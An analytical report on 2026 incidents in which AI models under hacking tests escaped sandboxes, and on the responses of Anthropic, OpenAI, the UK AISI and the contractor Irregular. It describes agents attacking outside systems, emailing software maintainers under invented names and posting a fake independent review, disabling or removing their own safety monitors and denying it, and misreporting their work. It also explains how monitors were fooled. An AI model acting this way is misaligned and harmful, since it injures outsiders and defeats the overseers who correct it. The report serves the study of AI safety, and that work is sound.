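*Addressing Recent Incidents*, which Irregular published on 14 August, gives the contractor's account. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for one scenario and checked whether it was already in use, but missed a little-known website with that name. The firm usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong, generally after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools were little help, because they flag most of the attacks that a model is supposed to make in a hacking test. Anthropic's environment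 reviewers had the same problem with false alarms.

Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its three July incidents came from three different ones. The duplicate name explains why some models chose a particular victim, but not why they could reach it. Irregular also wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's confirmation came about five weeks later.

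Irregular would not tell a reporter whether the AI hacking incidents had affected other clients, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. A week later, The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported security experts' complaints that the company's published account still gave no total.

Sharing a contractor makes developers more likely to be exposed together, even if that contractor is no more careless than its competitors. Suppose any contractor has a 5% chance of leaving a connection open for all its customers. If four developers each use a different contractor, the chance that all four are exposed is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. If they share one, the chance is 1 in 20, although the average number of exposed developers is 0.2 in both cases. Sharing also means that one discovery can protect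 everyone, as long as the contractor passes it on, as Irregular did within two days in OpenAI's case.

Sharing a testing firm can also make each customer less likely to check it. A developer may reasonably assume that a firm trusted by three rivals has set up its network properly, but the rivals may assume the same. Switching firms is also difficult. Irregular has about 35 employees, and an industry executive told CNBC that it is one of the few organisations able to do such demanding security tests, Antena 3 reports.

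An open connection may not have looked like an error to Irregular's engineers. According to CyberScoop, the company argues that realistic tests sometimes require controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. It has promised to document each test's set-up and assumptions more clearly with its customers, which suggests that the existing records were not clear enough to prevent the misunderstanding. Semafor reported that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

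Constantin argues that the shared cause makes this largely a story about managing suppliers, rather than four companies independently losing control of their models. This fairly corrects the impression the separate announcements gave. But the developers still bear responsibility, because they hired Irregular and agreed to reduce the safeguards. Anthropic also wrote the false statement in the prompt and held records showing what had happened. Irregular was responsible for building an environment that matched what its customers expected. The owners of the hacked systems had not agreed to any part of the testing.

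By the end of August, no one had found the same problem at other evaluators. METR (2026) reported that a preliminary scan of its own tests had found no evidence of models hacking outsiders, though those tests may have given models fewer opportunities to do so.

### Anthropic revises its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a training failure. It said the models had treated real systems as fictional because the prompt misled them. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

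Researchers showed each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received during its incident, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of these items probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. In further replays, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to say so, but did not significantly change what it did. In most cases, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

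Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records from the company it attacked, which the July disclosure had not mentioned. The first explanation was more favourable to Anthropic because it put most of the blame on a faulty setting at another company. But Anthropic wrote it within a week of finding the incidents, and Anthropic itself corrected it.

The September analysis also revealed a questionable decision during Mythos 5's training. Anthropic had a few early environments designed to teach a model to accept failure. Their tasks contained a legitimate obstacle, and the model earned a reward only if it stopped without trying to get around the obstacle. Staff were unsure of the environments' quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

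Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them. The second version also had new penalties for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on safety evaluations, but the difference was no larger than the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much easier to use, so Anthropic chose it, expecting customers to agree.

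Anthropic now calls removing the environments a mistake. In a later comparison, Mythos 5 had a median score of 4 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while a version with more of this training scored 2. That version was trained on a broader set of environments than Anthropic had when it decided to remove them, so the result does not prove that the original few would have prevented the attack.

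The decision shows that commercial considerations can matter even when nobody ignores a known danger. Staff could see that one version was easier to use, but their safety tests were too imprecise to show whether it was also more dangerous. A difference within the normal variation may be harmless, or it may be real but too small for the test to detect. If a developer always treats such differences as harmless, small losses of safety can add up.

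### Pauses and new rules for evaluators

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, as soon as staff saw signs that a model might have reached the internet and before they had confirmed any break-in. OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after a similar sign in June. Anthropic's decision was easier because OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July had shown how badly such a test could end.

Internal tests resumed after a brief pause, and outside tests resumed once Anthropic had new rules in place. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting manual review at the end of August. Meanwhile, engineers built a program that blocks a model's attempts to probe or escape its environment, ends the task and alerts a person. When they searched records of recent internal tests, they found several faulty sandbox settings that models had used,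 though none had led to a break-in outside. These near misses on Anthropic's own computers showed that Irregular was not alone in making such mistakes.

Adding safeguards helps less when one error can defeat several of them. Anthropic tested an existing monitor, meant to catch sabotage and reckless behaviour, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic says its new blocking program reliably catches all this behaviour, but it built the program after learning of the incidents.

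The new rules for outside evaluators add to the basic sandbox and monitoring requirements. Before every evaluation, evaluators should confirm that the environment is sealed. They should first have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, since models often look elsewhere when they can't reach their target, as happened in at least two of the July incidents. Prompts must now tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access.

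These rules would probably have prevented the incidents, but evaluators will need time to follow them. Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length, while Irregular typically has two or three days for the whole job, and the rules do not guarantee longer deadlines. They also do not make anyone at Anthropic responsible for confirming that an evaluator has done the checks. Anthropic has separately promised to work more rigorously with its suppliers, which could fill that gap.

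### METR's investigation

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. It initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR can examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with its investigators. This access is much broader than what METR and Redwood had for their review of the Hugging Face intrusion, and METR can use it to ask who was supposed to check the internet connection. But the access Anthropic described is to its own staff and records, so METR may hear only one side of the misunderstanding with Irregular.

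*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic also gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for broader safety reviews. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who welcomed the step but doubted that six people could audit a frontier developer. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents and to leave some unread.

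## The UK AI Security Institute's test on the live internet, July 2026

Outside evaluators check developers' models, but they also run dangerous tests themselves. On 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a hacking test with reduced safeguards and an open connection to the internet. AISI is part of a government department, as Dunton notes in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026), so it has no product to sell or rival to beat to market. Its test shows that risky testing does not require commercial competition.

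### A sandbox that protected only one side

The test took place on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Agents had to break into three connected environments and find a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff tested seven models in a total of 122 runs to compare an existing range with a new one. They switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

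AISI allowed internet access for two reasons. The agents needed to download tools, and a test without the internet could underestimate a model, since a capable human attacker would have it too. The first reason would justify a list of approved download sites, but not an open connection. The second is stronger, because real attackers look things up and use outside services. But AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it gave the least restricted connection to agents it had told to attack something.

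Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems but did not protect anyone outside AISI. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines. The prompt listed the target networks and named several systems as off limits, but OpenAI reports that the prompt did not explain how agents could and could not use the internet. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

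AISI monitored its systems for suspicious traffic as part of its general security, but it had nothing designed to follow the agents' actions and block them during a run. Its incident report mentions no stopping rule set in advance and does not name anyone who approved the test. The report describes the evaluation as routine and internet access as a default, so nobody may have had to approve the connection for this test. OpenAI has since promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access in outside tests, but it did not say whether it knew this one had access.

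### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside what the test allowed. Its figures imply this division between the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

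A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one long effort. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced the sequence from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people will use.

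The agent needed the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to approve its code. It looked them up and emailed them under invented names. When another user warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to post a favourable review that looked independent, and thanked that account for the verification. A maintainer still refused the code. The whole sequence took about a day and a half.

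One wary outsider ran some of the agent's code in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the agent briefly had full control inside the container and watched for login details but obtained none.

The difference between the two models' rates is hard to interpret because the runs affected each other. In a separate run, Mythos 5 created 145 code repositories on GitHub, according to Chaos Labs. One agent left public messages there offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved a login token that another developer's agent had left in public, and Sol might have taken neither action if tested alone.

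AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledged that some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances, and that in several cases the outcome depended on people's vigilance. This was therefore a near miss, because the last safeguard was a stranger's judgement. AISI's finding also relies on a narrow idea of harm, since the maintainers had to deal with a campaign of lies from a government test they had never agreed to join. AISI planned an independent review by METR, but the two had not agreed its scope when AISI published its account on 4 August.

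### The alert and the warnings before it

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's actions within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that later that day AISI cut off all users' access to the tested models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August.

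AISI responded much faster than OpenAI had to its own alert a month earlier, although it had OpenAI's experience to learn from. But the alert came partly by luck. The agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions, and without them it might have carried on for longer.

AISI had also published its own warning on 21 July, the same day as OpenAI's disclosure. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked in its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat. In one test, which a faulty set-up had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

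AISI responded by strengthening its own systems, which was a sensible defence against the attack it had just seen but did nothing to protect people outside the institute. In the test that began four days later, some prompts were again faulty and misled agents into believing they could not solve the task within its limits. Agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

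Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets, while AISI wrote that it had not anticipated the extent and severity of what they did. Both can be right, because AISI had good reason to expect that a model would misuse the connection but had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. Its earlier case involved an attack on computers. A precaution against that kind of attack, such as blocking unapproved outside services, would also have stopped much of the manipulation.

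### Pressures on a public evaluator

Nothing published so far shows that time pressure affected this test. Comparing two cyber ranges has no obvious deadline, and AISI does not mention one. But outside evaluators often have little time with a model before its release, and a short deadline could make them careless. AISI warned in its July post that pressure to work quickly might make it difficult to check results properly.

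Competition might still have contributed indirectly. If developers race, as the models of competition suggest, they release more capable systems sooner, and a public evaluator has to update its precautions faster. AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of AI models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". This shows that AI progress outpaced AISI's review of its own practices, but not that competition sped up that progress.

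The evidence that AISI wanted realistic results is much stronger, since it gave this as a reason for the open connection. Irregular has made the same argument. Public evaluators may feel especially strong pressure to make tests realistic. In a 2024 account of its approach, AISI argued that state-backed evaluators have a special role in assessing risks to national security. A government that underestimates a model's hacking ability may prepare its defences too late, while the benefit of a strict sandbox is not visible when nothing goes wrong.

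AISI had little live supervision, so trust in supervision is unlikely to explain why it took the risk. It relied more on the models' own restraint, even though its research had found cheating in every model it checked. It had also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Like the developers, AISI was less cautious than its published findings warranted.

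Habit is the best-supported explanation. AISI describes reduced safeguards and live internet access as standard in its own hacking tests and common among other evaluators. But the same set-up can become much more dangerous when it is used to test a newer model. Suppose an older model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking an outsider in any one run. Over 122 independent runs, the chance of at least one attack is 1.2%. If a newer model's chance is 1 in 100 per run, the chance over 122 runs rises to 71%.

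Vaughan described NASA engineers who saw unexpected damage and widened their limits for acceptable damage to include it. AISI's open connection differs because it never broke AISI's rules. The impossible test that set off an alert is closer to her account, because AISI saw a warning sign, suffered no harm and kept allowing live access. But AISI also published the case and treated it as serious, and nobody has shown that its staff became less concerned about such events.

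AISI's case shows that an organisation can run a risky test without facing commercial competition. It can't show how much competition contributed at OpenAI or Anthropic, which had the same habits but also faced competition.

### The September simulation

On 28 September, AISI reported a test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month as its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. This time the targets and people were all simulated. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

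Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* covers Astra's behaviour in outside tests. A summary of her article on the site Plushcap lists false identities, use of credentials and proceeding without sufficient permission among the violations seen in simulations. These closely resemble the actions in July, but no real maintainer had to fend them off.

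Simulation also has scientific advantages. AISI had to stop its July test as soon as it understood what was happening, but it can let a simulated attack run to the end. It can also repeat the same situation many times and change one detail at a time. In a simulation, agents can't pick up accounts that others have left on a public website. Comparing how often two models attack is fair only under controlled conditions like these.

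The main drawback of a simulation is that it is less realistic, and a model may work out that it is being tested. In an experiment that AISI reported in April 2026, an agent in a sandbox identified the institute by name and reconstructed some of its recent research activity. A model that recognises a simulation might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The rate of attacks in a simulation could therefore be higher or lower than Astra's rate on the real internet.

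A live connection doesn't fully solve this problem. AISI could not establish when the July agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. AISI's early analysis gave "a mixed picture".

Simulated maintainers may also be more gullible than real ones, which would make the model's attacks succeed too often. A rate that counts only completed attacks also depends on both the model's willingness to attack and its skill. Suppose an older and a newer model each attempt an attack in 40% of runs, but the older one succeeds in a quarter of its attempts and the newer one in three-quarters. Their rates of completed attacks would be 10% and 30%, even though the newer model was no more willing to attack.

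OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions overall. This is compatible with AISI's result, because OpenAI was describing many kinds of violation, while AISI looked at one.

OpenAI's own tests also have limits. When OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

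### The case for the July test

The best argument for live testing is that it can reveal dangers nobody thought to simulate. AISI had not expected an agent to use the internet against real people, so a simulation designed before July would probably not have included maintainers whom an agent could deceive. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of an agent, without specific instructions, showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person.

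The public had good reason to want to know this. People who maintain shared software learned that an apparently independent reviewer might be the same agent that wrote the code. The finding was also somewhat independent of the companies. Out-Law notes that some commentators suspected that the developers' disclosures were publicity for powerful products, but AISI had no such product to promote. It published its account a week after the alert and followed in October with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. Anthropic planned a study of the same records.

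The value of an unexpected discovery doesn't show that the decision to run the test was reasonable, because the people who chose the set-up were trying to compare two cyber ranges and could expect a much smaller benefit than they got. Someone had weighed the risk for older models, but AISI has published no assessment of it for the models it tested in July.

AISI also left out precautions that would not have spoiled its measurement. It could have told agents to leave outside systems alone, confirmed that every task was solvable, and monitored runs live for agents creating accounts or contacting people. AISI has since promised to check its tasks further, use monitoring that can block actions during a run, and require staff to justify internet access each time.

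If such a monitor had stopped the agent's first suspicious message before delivery, AISI would still have learned that Mythos 5 was willing to contact a stranger under a false name. It would not have learned how the agent responded to a real person who became suspicious, but finding that out required involving someone who had not agreed to take part.

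## OpenAI after the intrusion, August to October 2026

AISI's staff ended their July test about an hour after an alert. Three weeks later, on 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitors now page the safety, security and research teams when an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. Those teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

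The new rule shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue a test, because doubt alone is now a reason to stop. In June, on-call staff saw suspicious scanning and advised that the test could continue. But a new rule is weak evidence that an organisation has learned, since NASA also reformed after Challenger and then lost Columbia. OpenAI's response to the next agent escape, 33 days after the announcement, is better evidence.

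### The August pause

Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs.

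The new monitoring closed the most obvious gap. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, so it would have covered ExploitGym. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, a Romanian summary of Reuters reporting, cites one unnamed source as saying that about a quarter of the engineers who run OpenAI's production systems moved to security work in August.

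OpenAI gave something up by taking these measures, but it took them after a public embarrassment, so they are weak evidence of what it would have done without one. One motive did come from the company's own research, which led it to conclude on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability. The slowdown was short. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the largest run restarted on 28 August.

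### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI had designed its August controls so that a break-in at one service would not by itself give agents internet access. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got online through a configuration error and queried an outside chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company contained the incident.

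Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, gave a less flattering account when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. No court has tested his allegations. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, he alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, OpenAI reacted faster than on 19 July, when staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test, but still took four times as long as the 30 minutes it had given its teams to judge a top-priority alert.

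OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement acknowledging that these agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI had cut back its environments' outside connections after July but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one" of these services. The July escape had also gone through a shared service with an outside connection.

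OpenAI prepared this restart much better than the one on 7 July. This time it attacked its own defences, fixed what it found and decided to train frontier models without live internet access, giving them a stored copy of the web instead. It intends to keep the block until it considers its safeguards adequate.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | When OpenAI made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | The largest training run restarted | September |
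| 20 September | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | 25 September, with the wider pause |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The same day |
| 1 October | Training of the most capable models resumed | 23 October |
| 3 and 6 October | Agents weakened monitoring during internal programming work | 20 October |

OpenAI announced the restart 22 days after it happened. On 4 October, The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) still reported that the company had stopped training its most advanced models. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, apparently starting with the escape on 20 September. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that California counts only five, apparently starting with the announcement on 25 September.

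*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had told staff earlier that month that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with its rivals, although agreement could be difficult. In November, he and Greg Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for shared standards. OpenAI has an interest in emphasising that disadvantage, but it is plausible. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so even 11 days could matter.

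### A cancelled model and two weakened monitors

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, 2026).

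OpenAI found these faults in its own tests and acted before the model reached the public. This is the period's best example of the company stopping before an accident instead of after one. But customers also dislike a model that misreports its own work, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for the decision. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business.

The October cases were more troubling because they involved the monitors OpenAI had come to rely on. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two of them. One agent turned off alerts to the security team after a person had told it not to send workplace messages. Another removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied it. OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

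OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the agents' behaviour. The agents may have followed instructions too eagerly, or they may have tended to avoid monitoring. Clearer instructions might solve the first problem but probably not the second. OpenAI could remove the agents' ability to alter the system that was checking them without waiting to learn why they had used it.

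Outside reviewers found a similar weakness. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that, during a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

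### Robinson's argument against trial and error

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 of its launches. He resigned and published the essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* in The Atlantic on 3 October. Mint quotes his view that OpenAI's approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

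A company that solves problems only as they arise can act only after some of them have happened, and those failures can do more harm as models become more capable, even if the company learns from each one. Robinson wanted AI companies to make more use of safety expertise from other fields. He compared the precautions he had in mind to the overlapping protections at nuclear plants and busy airports, which keep one human error from becoming a disaster. He also argued that before building much more capable models, developers need new science showing that models will make safe choices when nobody is watching.

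An invented example shows why learning from past failures may not be enough. Suppose the first generation of a model has a 20% chance of causing an accident that does $10 million of damage. With each new generation, what developers have learned halves the chance of an accident, but the model's greater ability triples the damage.

| Generation | Chance of an accident | Damage if it happens | Average expected loss |
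|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | $10 million | $2 million |
| Third | 5% | $90 million | $4.5 million |
| Sixth | 0.6% | $2.4 billion | $15 million |

Judged by its number of accidents, the company would seem to be getting steadily safer, even though its expected losses rose more than sevenfold. Trial and error reduces expected losses only if each round of learning cuts the chance of an accident by a larger factor than new abilities increase the damage from one.

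Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control future AI systems, had made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Similar complaints from two senior people, more than two years apart, are evidence of a lasting problem, though employees who resign over safety are not a random sample of the staff. Robinson's job also gave him a closer view of product launches than of the tests that went wrong in July.

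OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. It also said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Events in August and September support that claim. They also partly support Robinson, because the two main pauses each followed an escape.

### The case for releasing AI in stages

The main alternative to Robinson's view is iterative deployment, which means releasing AI in stages and learning from how people use each version. If serious faults will appear anyway, it is better to find them while models are relatively weak. Testers can't imagine every situation, as AISI found in July, and businesses and governments need time to adapt. A developer that worked in secret until it considered its model perfect might release a far more powerful one into an unprepared world.

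Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have made a related argument for spreading AI widely. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes their comparison with cars, which society made safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws without stopping people from driving. They want a similar "resilience ecosystem" of organisations that can withstand and recover from AI's failures.

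The comparison works best for failures that are limited and reversible. Engineers can study a car crash and improve the next design, and the crash does not spread to other cars. Robinson, however, worried that autonomous agents might act like ransomware gangs and lock hospitals out of their computer systems, and many of these failures could happen at once.

Iterative deployment is also a poor defence of the July test, since most of the harm came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Releasing products gradually does not require testing unreleased models without monitors. The two positions are closer than they appear, because a developer could release models in stages and still demand strong evidence of safety before each training run.

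### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

OpenAI moved towards such a requirement on 28 September. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models develop new and unpredictable behaviour, which makes them harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

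According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them too when deciding whether to develop or release a system. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea during training, when a model can already do harm.

Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation must cover how developers train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. An employee from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time,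 the run pauses automatically. The automatic pause would address the delay that California alleges on 20 September.

OpenAI's own records suggest what a safety case would have had to show before the hacking tests restarted on 7 July:

| Claim the case would need to support | Evidence in early July |
|---|---|
| Agents can't get out through the package store | Staff had fixed the known flaws, and three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed |
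| Another protection will work if the sandbox fails | No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning |
| Each agent works alone | Staff had seen agents exchanging messages in May and June |
| The tasks don't push agents to look elsewhere | ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible |
| Staff can stop every run quickly | OpenAI had no tool for halting all tests of one type |

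Only the first claim had any supporting evidence. Reviewers could have rejected the case just by noticing how much depended on one recently repaired service, without imagining an attack on Hugging Face.

They could have done this only if the case was honest and complete. In July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board, and an author who also did not know might have written that agents worked alone. NASA also produced detailed reviews and waivers for the O-rings, but these documents left out or played down important facts. The dissenting report is a sensible precaution against this, as long as its author can question other teams and read their records.

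The September proposal may also have missed the most relevant activity, because it required documentation for training runs and the July intrusion came from an evaluation. OpenAI broadened its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, which described safety reviews between the stages of training, internal use and public release. Its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can examine these decisions, but OpenAI wrote that they "may be reviewed", so it did not promise that anyone outside the research teams would examine every one.

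### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around 1 October, including the two who had investigated the July intrusion. It had just announced that it wanted employees to write dissenting reports. Mint reports that the company cited policy violations involving sensitive information. The two investigators deny wrongdoing.

Both sides could be partly right. A company trying to secure dangerous models has good reason to enforce its rules on information, even against people whose work it values. But investigators have to share information to do their jobs, so strict enforcement can affect them more than other staff. Outsiders could judge the dismissals better if they knew what the researchers shared and with whom, whether a manager had approved it, and how OpenAI treated employees in other departments who had done the same.

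Whatever the reason for the dismissals, someone asked to write a dissenting report might now worry about which records they can safely cite. OpenAI could reduce that worry by stating in advance what dissenters may read and whom they may tell.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, noted that OpenAI and other developers had often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

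OpenAI began to disclose some incidents faster. In late August it published the first notes that an agent had left in May, more than three months earlier. It disclosed the September escape after five days and the October monitoring cases after about two weeks.

OpenAI handled an Australian case much worse, by its own account. Its models had gained unintended access to Australian government websites during internal training and testing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and acknowledged that the company had responded inadequately. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges attacks on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

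Prompt disclosure matters most to the people affected, who can't change their passwords or check their records until they know about an intrusion. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The company can notify a victim privately within hours and publish later, once it understands what happened. The September guidelines call for telling affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishing the findings when the investigation ends.

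OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, it had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents when the state sued, or at most about a third. Some of the unreported incidents may have been trivial, and losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily mean that it carried out a successful attack. But a company that has promised to disclose events of uncertain significance has less justification for withholding incidents because they might be trivial.

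Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. Infobae reports that after his subpoena of 30 September, OpenAI sent a 14-page letter about already public facts, without the documents he had asked for. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July and would keep cooperating. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reports his objection that the state had singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer has identified.

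### Do more incident reports mean worse conduct?

Bonta presented the intrusion as "only one of 80 known incidents" and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The same number could come from a company that had finally started looking. The number of incidents the public hears about depends on four things:

published incidents = runs × incidents per run × share detected × share published

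The first two give the true number of incidents. In this invented example, the number of published incidents rises from 5 to 20 for two very different reasons:

| Situation | True incidents | Share detected | Share published | Published incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Agents misbehave less, but monitoring improves | 50 | 80% | 50% | 20 |
| Agents misbehave more, and monitoring stays the same | 400 | 10% | 50% | 20 |

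Better detection must explain part of OpenAI's total, because the company has been searching old records since July and has greatly expanded its monitoring. It can't explain all of it, because the escape in September and the monitoring cases in October were new events after the August reforms. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether such events became more or less common per run.

OpenAI could find out by running its current monitor over records from before and after the reforms. It should then count incidents by the date they happened, and per thousand runs so that doubling the number of tests doesn't look like a decline in safety. It should also count serious incidents separately from minor ones, because a fall in harmless mistakes could hide a rise in attacks on outsiders.

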